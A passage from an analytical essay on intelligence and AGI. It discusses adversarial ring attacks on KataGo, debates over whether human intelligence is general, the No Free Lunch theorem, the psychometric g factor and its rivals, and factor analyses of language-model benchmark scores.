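The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games of a new test.

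The researchers trained another attacker against the corrected version of KataGo. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

Go researchers measure a program's lookahead in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

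Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No single rating can represent these results, because each of the four would need a higher rating than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle.

The trick is also simple enough for a person to learn. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his own games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even when he gave the program a nine-stone head start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the same trick against several other leading Go programs.

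### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attack with a ring was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that looked ahead even a little. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it won again with a slightly different ring.

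Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had much more practice with rings. They trained a KataGo network over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. They also built a new Go program on a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

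| Go program | Visits per move | Win rate of the best ring attack reported at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with some ring practice | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more ring practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Every defended program still lost regularly to some ring attack, often from an attacker trained with a small fraction of the computing used to train the program. The usual type of network is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may never have to learn that its way of judging groups fails for rings. These tests are from 2024,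 and later versions of KataGo may resist these attacks better.

### Missing understanding or a blind spot

One reading is that KataGo never understood Go and had only learned which patterns tend to win. The rule for capturing a ring is the same as for any other group, and a beginner can apply it by counting the empty points. Attempts to fix KataGo's weakness with rings support this reading, because a player who understood why rings are vulnerable wouldn't need separate practice for each shape. After practising one kind of ring, KataGo could still lose to a longer one, or to one with a different group inside, although people find these variations about equally easy to handle.

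Tseng and colleagues also found a second weakness, unrelated to rings. KataGo would give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented it from taking one back. Its network receives a signal that marks the moves this rule forbids, but KataGo didn't use it properly. The language models that could define a rhyme scheme but then failed to complete a rhyme had a similar problem.

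The other reading is that KataGo has a blind spot, as people do. A person who understands perspective still sees two equal lines as unequal in an optical illusion. Finding the attack took more than 2,000 days of computing on a single graphics processor, against an opponent that never changed. Nobody has been able to search a human champion for weaknesses in this way. KataGo had also been in wide public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses.

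The result looks so foolish partly because KataGo fails to learn from its losses, which is different from failing to understand the game. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would be suspicious the next time. KataGo's parameters don't change during play, so it can lose the thousandth game the same way it lost the first. A human champion who forgot each game after playing it might do badly too.

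Neither reading seems quite right by itself. The fairest description is that KataGo lacks a general understanding of when a group is safe, but has a very good substitute that fails for some unusual shapes. It plays far too well in positions that have never occurred before to be relying on memorised answers, so it must grasp a great deal about Go. But its failure is more serious than the blind-spot reading suggests. People can learn that the lines in an illusion are equal and reason accordingly, even though the lines still look unequal, whereas KataGo had thousands of practice games with rings and still didn't learn a rule that covered them all. Winning nearly every ordinary game was poor evidence of how it would handle those shapes, because games against sensible opponents hardly ever produced them.

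### Humans as specialists

People may have gaps in their intelligence that only a different kind of mind would notice, just as a superhuman Go player can have a gap that an amateur would notice. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people do have such gaps, and that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". Co-author Yann LeCun is a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for many years.

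They reject two reasons for calling human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. In their view both arguments are circular, because anyone who makes them chooses tasks that people already do and then finds that people can do them. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, so we find walking easy and chess hard, though for computers it is the other way round.

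Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He loses to any good chess program, and such programs are no longer hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people in general are bad at it. LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that this is because people have too little memory, and are too slow, to explore the tree of possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

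The example shows that human performance is an arbitrary top for a scale. It is much weaker evidence that people aren't general, because generality depends on how many kinds of task they can manage, not on whether they are the best at any. A decathlete who loses every event to a specialist is still an all-round athlete. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) reports that many researchers object to LeCun on these grounds and contrast people with "machine savants like calculators". Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a similar view, that humans are paradigm cases of general intelligence and that superhuman arithmetic doesn't make a calculator one.

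Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that many animals echolocate and that people can't do it at a high level. But some blind people have taught themselves to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, though humans almost certainly didn't evolve to do it. The example is therefore better evidence of a limit on how skilled people can become than of a limit on what they can learn.

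LeCun's more interesting argument is that people can't notice what they are missing. Fast Company quotes him as saying that generality is "simply an illusion", because the problems we can grasp are the ones we can think of. This would explain why people feel general whether or not they are. But people can notice some of their limitations, since they can describe many problems that they are very bad at solving. LeCun gave route planning and solving equations as examples in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. There may be other problems that nobody can even state, but no one can give an example of one, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

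### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues use the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no learner could be truly general, and that any definition of AGI that requires true generality is therefore impossible to meet. The theorem has several versions. In 1996, David Wolpert proved the one for learning from examples, which is about problems where each input has one of two labels. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that, averaged over all such problems, every learner is right exactly 50% of the time on inputs it hasn't seen.

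Three inputs are enough to show why. Suppose there are three mushrooms, A, B and C, each either edible (E) or poisonous (P). A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. The Repeater guesses that C has the same label as B, and the Reverser guesses that it has the opposite one. There are eight ways to label the mushrooms.

| A | B | C | Repeater's guess | Reverser's guess |
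|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | E | E | E, right | P, wrong |
| E | E | P | E, wrong | P, right |
| E | P | E | P, wrong | E, right |
| E | P | P | P, right | E, wrong |
| P | E | E | E, right | P, wrong |
| P | E | P | E, wrong | P, right |
| P | P | E | P, wrong | E, right |
| P | P | P | P, right | E, wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight rows, and no rule would do better. A learner sees only the labels of A and B, and each pair of labels appears in two rows, once with C edible and once with C poisonous. Any guess for that pair is therefore right in one row and wrong in the other. A learner that tosses a coin also averages 50%.

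The result depends on counting all eight rows equally. If B and C belong to the same species, and mushrooms of one species are always alike, then only the four rows in which B and C match are possible. The Repeater is right in all four and the Reverser in none.

Counting every row equally is therefore a strong assumption about the world, though it looks neutral. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) explains that this assumption makes past examples worthless as evidence about new ones. Under it, people who had seen a blue sky every day for a thousand years would have to consider a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

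Nearly all the problems in such an average look like random noise, with no pattern to learn. If we write the labels of a long list of inputs as a string of zeros and ones, fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. The 2023 paper argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that neural networks happen to suit that structure. The 2011 paper's remedy is Occam's razor, the same preference for simplicity that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments.

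The theorem rules out a learner that beats every other learner on every logically possible problem. It also means that any successful learner, human or artificial, relies on assumptions about what the world is like. But our world has regularities, and the theorem doesn't rule out a learner that does well on most problems in such a world.

Goldfeder and colleagues offer a second version of the argument that doesn't need the theorem. They argue that a learner dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist will beat it. This would be convincing if the tasks had nothing in common, but someone who learns to read can use that skill to study both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and can hurt when they compete for the system's capacity. Which effect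 is stronger depends on the particular tasks and system, so a theorem about all possible tasks can't settle it.

### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun's podcast remarks confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to The Decoder, Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it meets. He calls a system general if its design would let it learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and large AI models both come close to this because they are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program.

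The distinction between general and universal is sound, and it answers the argument from the No Free Lunch theorem, because a general intelligence doesn't have to beat every rival on every conceivable problem. But the appeal to Turing machines sets the standard too low. Searle's man in the room, with his rulebook and unlimited paper, could carry out any program, including a chess program that would beat Carlsen. An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory. If this were enough for generality, nearly every computer would qualify, and the word would no longer distinguish people from calculating machines that have never learned anything. Carrying out a program is also different from learning it from experience, and nobody has shown that people could learn everything computable, even with unlimited time.

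Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. This is correct, but the same is true of every machine anyone could build. Their count also includes patternless functions that no one has any reason to learn. Their standard is therefore too high to distinguish a person from a thermostat, and Hassabis's is too low to do so.

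Hassabis argues more convincingly that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that human adaptability is confined to "the range of tasks that we evolved to address". If they widened that range to include calculus and aircraft design, it would no longer be narrow.

LeCun could answer that people invented chess to suit themselves, and that a game nobody could play would never have become popular. This is a fair objection to the example of chess, but it works less well for science, because the behaviour of electrons and viruses wasn't designed for human convenience, and people have still learned to predict a good deal of it. That took instruments, writing and centuries of cooperation, so it is uncertain how much of this generality belongs to a single brain and how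 much to a society that stores what its members find out. The evidence that individuals are limited is stronger. For example, people did no better than a basic learning algorithm in the test of simple environments described earlier.

Generality is probably best treated as a matter of degree, measured against a stated range of tasks. People are much more general than Deep Blue, or any one of AlphaZero's networks, over almost any range people would likely specify, but they are specialists compared with an imaginary learner that could handle every pattern a computer could produce.

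### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. It doesn't need to have the skills already or be a single model. They expect a set of specialists to do better than one generalist, and cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system that succeeded by concentrating on one problem.

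They acknowledge that their definition is close to Chollet's, but unlike him, they refuse to call such a system general and reject human performance as the benchmark. Their second objection has some force, because a test that stops at the human level can't detect abilities that people lack, and human performance doesn't help in judging a system at tasks that people can't do.

SAI is still a broad goal. It covers everything people can learn to do and more, which is a wider range than most definitions of AGI require. It therefore keeps most of what people meant by "general". The definition also depends on which tasks outside the human range are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave that for others to settle. They say the choice hardly affects their argument, but it would affect any measurement, just as the choice of weights did under Legg and Hutter's formula.

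Their measure is how fast a system acquires new skills, and they regard this as an advantage over definitions that can't be tested. They don't settle on a unit, writing mostly of adaptation time but also of efficiency under realistic limits on resources. AlphaZero adapted to chess in far less time than Carlsen did, and DeepMind could have shortened that time further by buying more chips, but Carlsen needed far fewer games. A laboratory reporting progress towards SAI could choose whichever unit suited its system, unless everyone had agreed on one beforehand.

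## The general factor in human test scores

Psychologists routinely rank people by a single intelligence score, whereas ranking AlphaZero and Carlsen as learners requires choosing a unit of measurement first. The statistical reason for using a single score is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. This pattern is the basis for the general factor, or g.

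Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, found this pattern at an English preparatory school. He compared the pupils' ranks in four subjects and in music, and tested how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. The table gives the correlation between each pair of results. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and 0 means one does not help predict the other.

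| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, which psychologists call the positive manifold. Musical ability correlated more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination. Spearman noticed that the correlations shrink almost without exception down each column and from left to right along each row. He explained this by supposing that all six results depend on one general ability, some more than others, and that each also depends on something specific to itself. If one result correlates 0.9 with the general ability and another correlates 0.6, they should correlate 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with each other.

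Spearman then made the bolder claim that whatever ratings of children's intelligence had in common was exactly what tests of telling apart tones, shades and weights had in common. At a village school, the ratings and the tests correlated only 0.38 on average, but imprecise measurement lowers any correlation, so he corrected for it. The intelligence ratings correlated 0.55 with one another and the sensory tests 0.25, which gives 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1.02. From this and similar estimates he concluded that the true correlation was 1. His formula works when the errors are independent, but a real correlation can't exceed 1, so a result of 1.02 is a sign that the estimates are too imprecise to show an exact match.

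### From many scores to one component

Principal component analysis is a common way to combine many scores into one. The analyst first rescales each test to have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) of 1. The total variance of six tests is then 6. Next, the analyst finds the weighted sum of the six scores with the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the variance without limit. This weighted sum is the first component, and its variance divided by 6 is its share of the total.

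In Spearman's table, the first component has a variance of about 4.1, or 68% of the total. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual share across modern test batteries at 40 to 60%. Spearman's share is probably higher because subjects taught to the same boys by the same teachers overlap more than the tests in a typical battery. The method always produces a first component, so only its size is informative. With six completely unrelated tests, the largest component would still have a sixth of the variance, about 17%.

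A share of 50% describes differences among the people tested, not how much of each person's intelligence is general, and it would change in a group with a different mix of abilities. A score on the component places a person relative to the others in the group and has no natural unit or zero point, which makes it an awkward scale for a machine that wasn't in the group.

Test makers can strengthen the pattern without meaning to. *g versus c* reports that correlations between individual test questions are often low, zero or even negative, and suggests removing such questions from later versions of a test. This is sensible if the aim is to measure a general factor well, but it means that the pattern partly results from how the questions were chosen. This objection is weaker for Spearman's school subjects, because nobody had chosen them for their correlations.

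### Broad and narrow abilities

Even in Spearman's data, a single factor did not explain everything. He compared two kinds of Latin work with two kinds of French work, and found that what the Latin results had in common overlapped by only 74% with what the French results had in common. Each language also involved something of its own, which both kinds of work in that language shared but the other language did not.

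Later researchers found many such groups of related tests and arranged them in a hierarchy, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. The psychologist John Carroll supplied much of the evidence by surveying decades of earlier studies. Narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, are at the bottom. Tests of these abilities form clusters, which define broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned and can still use). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and g, at the top, summarises those correlations. AI researchers have since used this hierarchy to score machines.

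In this model, two people with the same overall score can have quite different abilities. Fluid reasoning usually declines from early adulthood, while crystallised knowledge starts to decline much later. A 25-year-old who reasons faster and a 70-year-old who knows more could therefore have the same overall score.

### Thomson's dice

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, which is just the first component of a set of scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that makes the scores correlate. Almost everyone accepts psychometric g. It summarises the scores but doesn't cause them, just as a share index rises because share prices rise and doesn't push them up. Candidates for psychological g include Spearman's "mental energy", the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, and a particular network in the brain.

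Godfrey Thomson's *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) showed that Spearman's evidence couldn't settle which kind of g he had found. Thomson used dice in place of mental abilities and scored ten imaginary tests by adding up dice. Some dice counted toward several tests, but none toward more than five. He and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys. The correlations between the tests passed Spearman's criterion for a general factor, although no die had affected all ten. Thomson had arranged the overlaps by hand, and he claimed only that Spearman's method couldn't distinguish general ability from a suitable set of overlaps, not that he had disproved general ability.

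Thomson later let chance determine how the tests overlapped. Suppose a mind has 1,000 elements whose strengths vary independently from person to person. Each test draws on a random half of them, and a person's score is the total strength of those 500. Any two tests then share about 250 elements, and their correlation is the number shared divided by the number in each, or about 250/500 = 0.5.

Six such tests all correlate equally with one another, so the first component weights them equally, and its variance is 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5. This is 58% of the total variance of 6, near the top of the usual range for human tests. Yet only about 16 of the 1,000 elements contribute to all six tests, and no single ability produces the scores.

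Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson had only cut general ability into pieces. Tredoux argues that an element that can contribute to any test, however different, is already a small piece of general ability, and that such elements, not chance, produce the correlations. This is right about what the model assumes, but a person's total over 1,000 independent elements is very different from a single capacity, because improving one element would leave the other 999 unchanged. In the example, the sum of the six test scores would still measure something real, since it would correlate about 0.93 with the person's total.

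### Shared processes and mutual help

Thomson's model attracted new interest after Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn returned to it in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed a more specific version called process overlap theory. They argue that most tests draw on a few executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, along with processes that only some kinds of test need. A weakness in the executive processes can therefore lower a person's scores on both verbal and spatial tests. In their theory, this overlap makes the tests correlate, and g is a result of it rather than an additional ability.

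In these accounts, the positive manifold arises because no test measures only one thing. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* points out that the correlations would disappear if each test did measure only one thing, though such tests are probably impossible to write.

Mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, would predict correlations even between pure tests. In their model, abilities start out unrelated but help one another to develop. A child who reads well can learn arithmetic from a book, for example. Each ability grows towards its own limit, and the other abilities push it further. With just reading and arithmetic, and a boost of a quarter each way, the model settles at

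reading = reading limit + 0.25 × arithmetic, and
arithmetic = arithmetic limit + 0.25 × reading.

If a child's limits in reading and arithmetic are both 6, both abilities reach 8. If another child has a reading limit of 10 and the same arithmetic limit of 6, reading reaches about 12.3 and arithmetic about 9.1. The second child is better at arithmetic only because of reading. Across many children whose two limits vary equally and are unrelated, the finished abilities would have a correlation of about 0.47.

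### Evidence for a cause

The usual evidence for a real g is weaker against these rivals than it looks. Krakauer cites a study in which the general factors from different test batteries correlated above 0.95, which suggests that they all measure the same thing. But the totals from two separate batteries of 20 of Thomson's random-half tests would also correlate about 0.95, because both batteries would sample the same pool thoroughly. Scores on g also predict education, job performance and health, but a good summary of many useful abilities would too.

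Simple tasks are more of a problem for Thomson's theory. In his model, the correlation between two tests depends on how many elements each draws on, so a test that used only 2% of the mind would correlate just 0.1 with one that used half. Tredoux reports that Hans Eysenck thought the theory unlikely for this reason, given results from reaction times and other elementary tasks. Spearman's pitch test raises a similar problem, because it correlated 0.66 with Classics. Process overlap theory can explain this, since telling nearly identical tones apart for half an hour takes sustained attention. But the theory is hard to test if its defenders can always find more processes in a simple task.

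This evidence rules out the idea that mental abilities are unrelated, but it doesn't rule out any of the main explanations of why they are related. The explanation hardly matters for ranking people on a set of tests, but it matters much more for predicting what happens outside the tests, or in a different kind of mind, where the same processes may not overlap and the same abilities may not help one another.

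### H.M. and savants

A correlation describes a group, and individuals can be large exceptions to it. Spearman noted that the best musician in his preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually". Brain injuries produce much more extreme exceptions.

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville operated on a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy, known to researchers as H.M., removing tissue deep in both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The operation reduced H.M.'s seizures but left him barely able to form new lasting memories of facts or events. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, but that he scored 67 on a memory scale that also had an average of 100. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without improving, and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar.

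H.M.'s IQ stayed normal because the test measured knowledge from before the operation and reasoning that took only a few minutes, both of which he still had. He was still intelligent by Gignac and Szodorai's definition, since he could reach novel goals. By Wang's, he had lost much of what matters, because he could no longer adapt to most new experience. He could still learn some things, though. When Milner later had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, even though he didn't remember having practised. One patient can't show that memory and reasoning are unrelated in other people, but his case does show that someone can have a normal IQ despite devastating memory loss.

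Savants have one outstanding ability alongside serious general difficulties. Some can name the weekday of almost any date but struggle with ordinary arithmetic. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied a man named Christopher, who couldn't live independently and scored far below average on nonverbal tests. His verbal scores were close to average, yet he could read and communicate in more than 15 languages. An average of his abilities wouldn't accurately describe his skill with languages or how well he managed daily life.

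### Multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner relied partly on cases like these in *Frames of Mind* (1983) to argue that people have several separate intelligences. He listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, understanding others and understanding oneself. He later added an eighth for recognising kinds of plants, animals and other things in nature. To qualify, an ability had to meet criteria such as being spared or lost separately after brain damage, and appearing by itself in savants or prodigies.

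Psychologists who favour g reply that one ability can be far stronger or weaker than the others in unusual brains, even though abilities correlate in most people. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of Gardner's eight intelligences. The tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding others all depended substantially on g. Bodily skill and some of the musical and self-knowledge tests depended on it less. Gardner objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic even when they were meant to measure something else. The objection is reasonable, but he had not offered a standard set of tests that would show the independence he claimed. Spearman's results also count against that independence, because musical ability at the school correlated above 0.5 with every academic subject.

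Robert Sternberg argued in 1985 that ordinary tests concentrate on analytical ability and neglect creative and practical ability. To measure practical ability, he and his colleagues asked people in a profession how they would handle realistic problems at work, and looked for knowledge that nobody had formally taught them. Gottfredson replied in 2003 that the claims for practical intelligence went far beyond the small body of evidence for it, while a very large body of evidence showed that g predicts performance in many jobs. Her argument is strong against replacing g with practical intelligence but weaker as a defence of a single number, because g leaves much of the difference in performance between workers unexplained, and jobs may require things no test has measured.

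The dispute is partly about what the word "intelligence" should cover. If musical ability is called an intelligence rather than a talent, an excellent musician with average reasoning counts as more intelligent overall. That choice is about what to value, and it doesn't change the correlation between musical and mathematical ability.

### Do people differ in how fast they learn?

Gottfredson's 1994 definition of intelligence included learning quickly, and Wang supposes that the better human problem-solvers must be the better learners. One large study suggests that people differ less in how fast they learn than teachers tend to think. Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues (2023) analysed 1.3 million practice attempts in 27 datasets from educational software. The learners, who numbered 6,946 according to ScienceAlert, ranged from late elementary school to college and studied mathematics, science,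 languages or computing.

For each student, the researchers estimated a starting point and a learning rate per practice attempt. They measured both in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), which allows for improvement being harder when a score is already high. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) restates the main figures. A typical student began at about 65% correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80%. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. For students at the same percentiles of learning rate, the figures were about eight and seven.

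Other studies using the same kind of model had similar results. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, found small differences in learning rate among more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. All three work for the company that makes the software, but they warn that the model is new and estimated some quantities poorly. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that college students' mathematical preparation strongly affected what they knew about chemistry at the start, but hardly affected how fast they learned it.

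A serious objection is that the study measures learning rates only during practice, which begins after a lesson. Skycak's *Critique of Paper* uses the study's figures to compare two students. One starts practice at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four questions, while the other starts at 55% and needs 13. Their rates are about 0.08 and 0.09 log-odds per question, so they count as equally fast in the model. But if both knew nothing before the lesson, the first learned far more from it, and the model counts that learning as starting knowledge. Skycak, who taught advanced mathematics to children, recalls one who mastered calculus with about 400 problems when his other pupils did about 4,000. This is one teacher's experience with very unusual children, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

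Lee and colleagues found a second problem by fitting the same model to 26 of the 27 data sets. Some students practised a skill only a few times, others hundreds. People usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through a student's first ten attempts is steeper than one through a hundred. When they kept only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118% across the 20 data sets they could compare. The spread in starting knowledge hardly changed. The larger estimate of the spread in learning rates isn't necessarily correct, but the smaller one depends on which attempts the analyst includes.

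Whether the differences in learning rate are "small" also depends on the comparison. In Lee and colleagues' fits to the full data, the typical average rate was about 0.09 per attempt and the typical standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.025. A student one standard deviation above that average would improve about 1.8 times as fast as a student one standard deviation below it. The gap looks minor in the original study because most students needed only a few attempts, but it could add up over years of schooling. The study also measured learning per attempt, not per hour, so a student who took twice as long over each question could still have an average learning rate.

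If Koedinger and colleagues are roughly right, learning speed is a poor candidate for the core of a person's level of intelligence. Students differed mainly in what they could already do, and a ranking by improvement per attempt would put most of them close together. That would weaken Wang's assumption about good problem-solvers, although some of the students' initial advantage may have come from learning faster in the past. The study is weaker evidence about g itself, because it used practice records rather than intelligence tests and covered narrow skills with prompt feedback. People may differ much more in working out what to learn, which is harder than learning a skill from well-designed exercises and closer to what Chollet's games without instructions require.

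## The general factor in AI benchmark scores

Researchers have applied the statistical methods behind g to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They usually find a general factor stronger than the one in human scores.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded results for 3,862 language models from a public website in March 2024. After removing near-copies, they compared the scores of the remaining 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for a wide range of human tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. They had also expected four narrower factors, like the broad abilities found in people, but found only one, which combined reading with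 knowledge.

The tests account for part of the difference from people. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so chance errors weaken the correlations less. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also unusually similar. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and none of the 12 involved spatial ability. For this reason, Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "intelligence". They say it is unclear whether the factor represents achievement or intelligence, although Krakauer describes them as having settled on achievement.

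Newer studies have found a similar pattern in newer models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a July 2026 leaderboard with complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Four of the benchmarks were meant to represent paid professional work or tool use, but they didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance.

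Researchers agree less about how many smaller factors there are. One common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a component only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Zhu kept one component under that rule. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) could have kept up to three, although the first explained almost 70% of the variance. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) describes an earlier study that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning across 29 models. Another study applied a more lenient rule to 44 benchmarks and found eight factors.

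A single number leaves out some information about these models, but not much. Zhu hid each of the four professional benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage of three factors held for the methods that predicted best, but disappeared with methods based on decision trees.

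### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers change how they build models. He collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, though more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five of his core benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). For these 19, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

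Leaving out GPQA Diamond gave him 22 models, which he divided into four periods.

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

According to Krakauer, the share peaked when every laboratory was training larger models on more text, which improved all abilities together. It fell when laboratories began to specialise, most visibly with the reasoning models of late 2024.

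The fall to 64% is very weak evidence for this, because the last period has only four models. If four models had unrelated scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still explain roughly 60% of the variance on average, since so few points nearly always line up to some extent. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

He puts more weight on the five-benchmark results, in which the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each period. He argues that this fall must reflect real differences in design, since release dates can't explain much of the difference between models released within a few months of each other.

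In an appendix, he tested whether chance could explain the components. He shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which removes any real connection between benchmarks, and recalculated the components each time. For the seven models of the third period, the actual first component was 77%, and only 5% of the shuffles gave one above about 58%. In all seven of his analyses, the first component passed this test and the second failed. The last period had too few models to test.

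The appendix therefore supports a general factor but not a second one. It also doesn't show that the general factor weakened, because it compares each period with shuffled scores, not with the other period. Each period has seven models, so one or two unusual models could account for much of the change. Scores bunching near the maximum could also have contributed. If every model gets 95 to 97% on school arithmetic, the remaining differences are mostly chance, and the test will correlate less with others even if no laboratory has specialised.

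Krakauer also looked for specialisation by subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlating what was left. MATH correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and GSM8K with HumanEval, but seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, once the general factor is removed, progress in one ability trades off against progress in another.

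The subtraction itself produces the negative average, so it is not evidence of such a trade-off. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it leaves roughly how far each score lies above or below the model's own average. Those differences must add up to about zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. If the five weights were exactly equal and the differences all varied by the same amount, the average correlation would be −1/4, almost exactly what he found. The pairs that stay positive are more informative, and they suggest that difficult reasoning and routine execution are somewhat distinct. But a model could improve at both and these negative correlations would still appear.

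He considers the change in the first component's weights the most consequential result. When he added DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark data, the component's direction turned by 6.4 degrees. That was large compared with the effect of adding other models, but two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart would rank most models almost identically.

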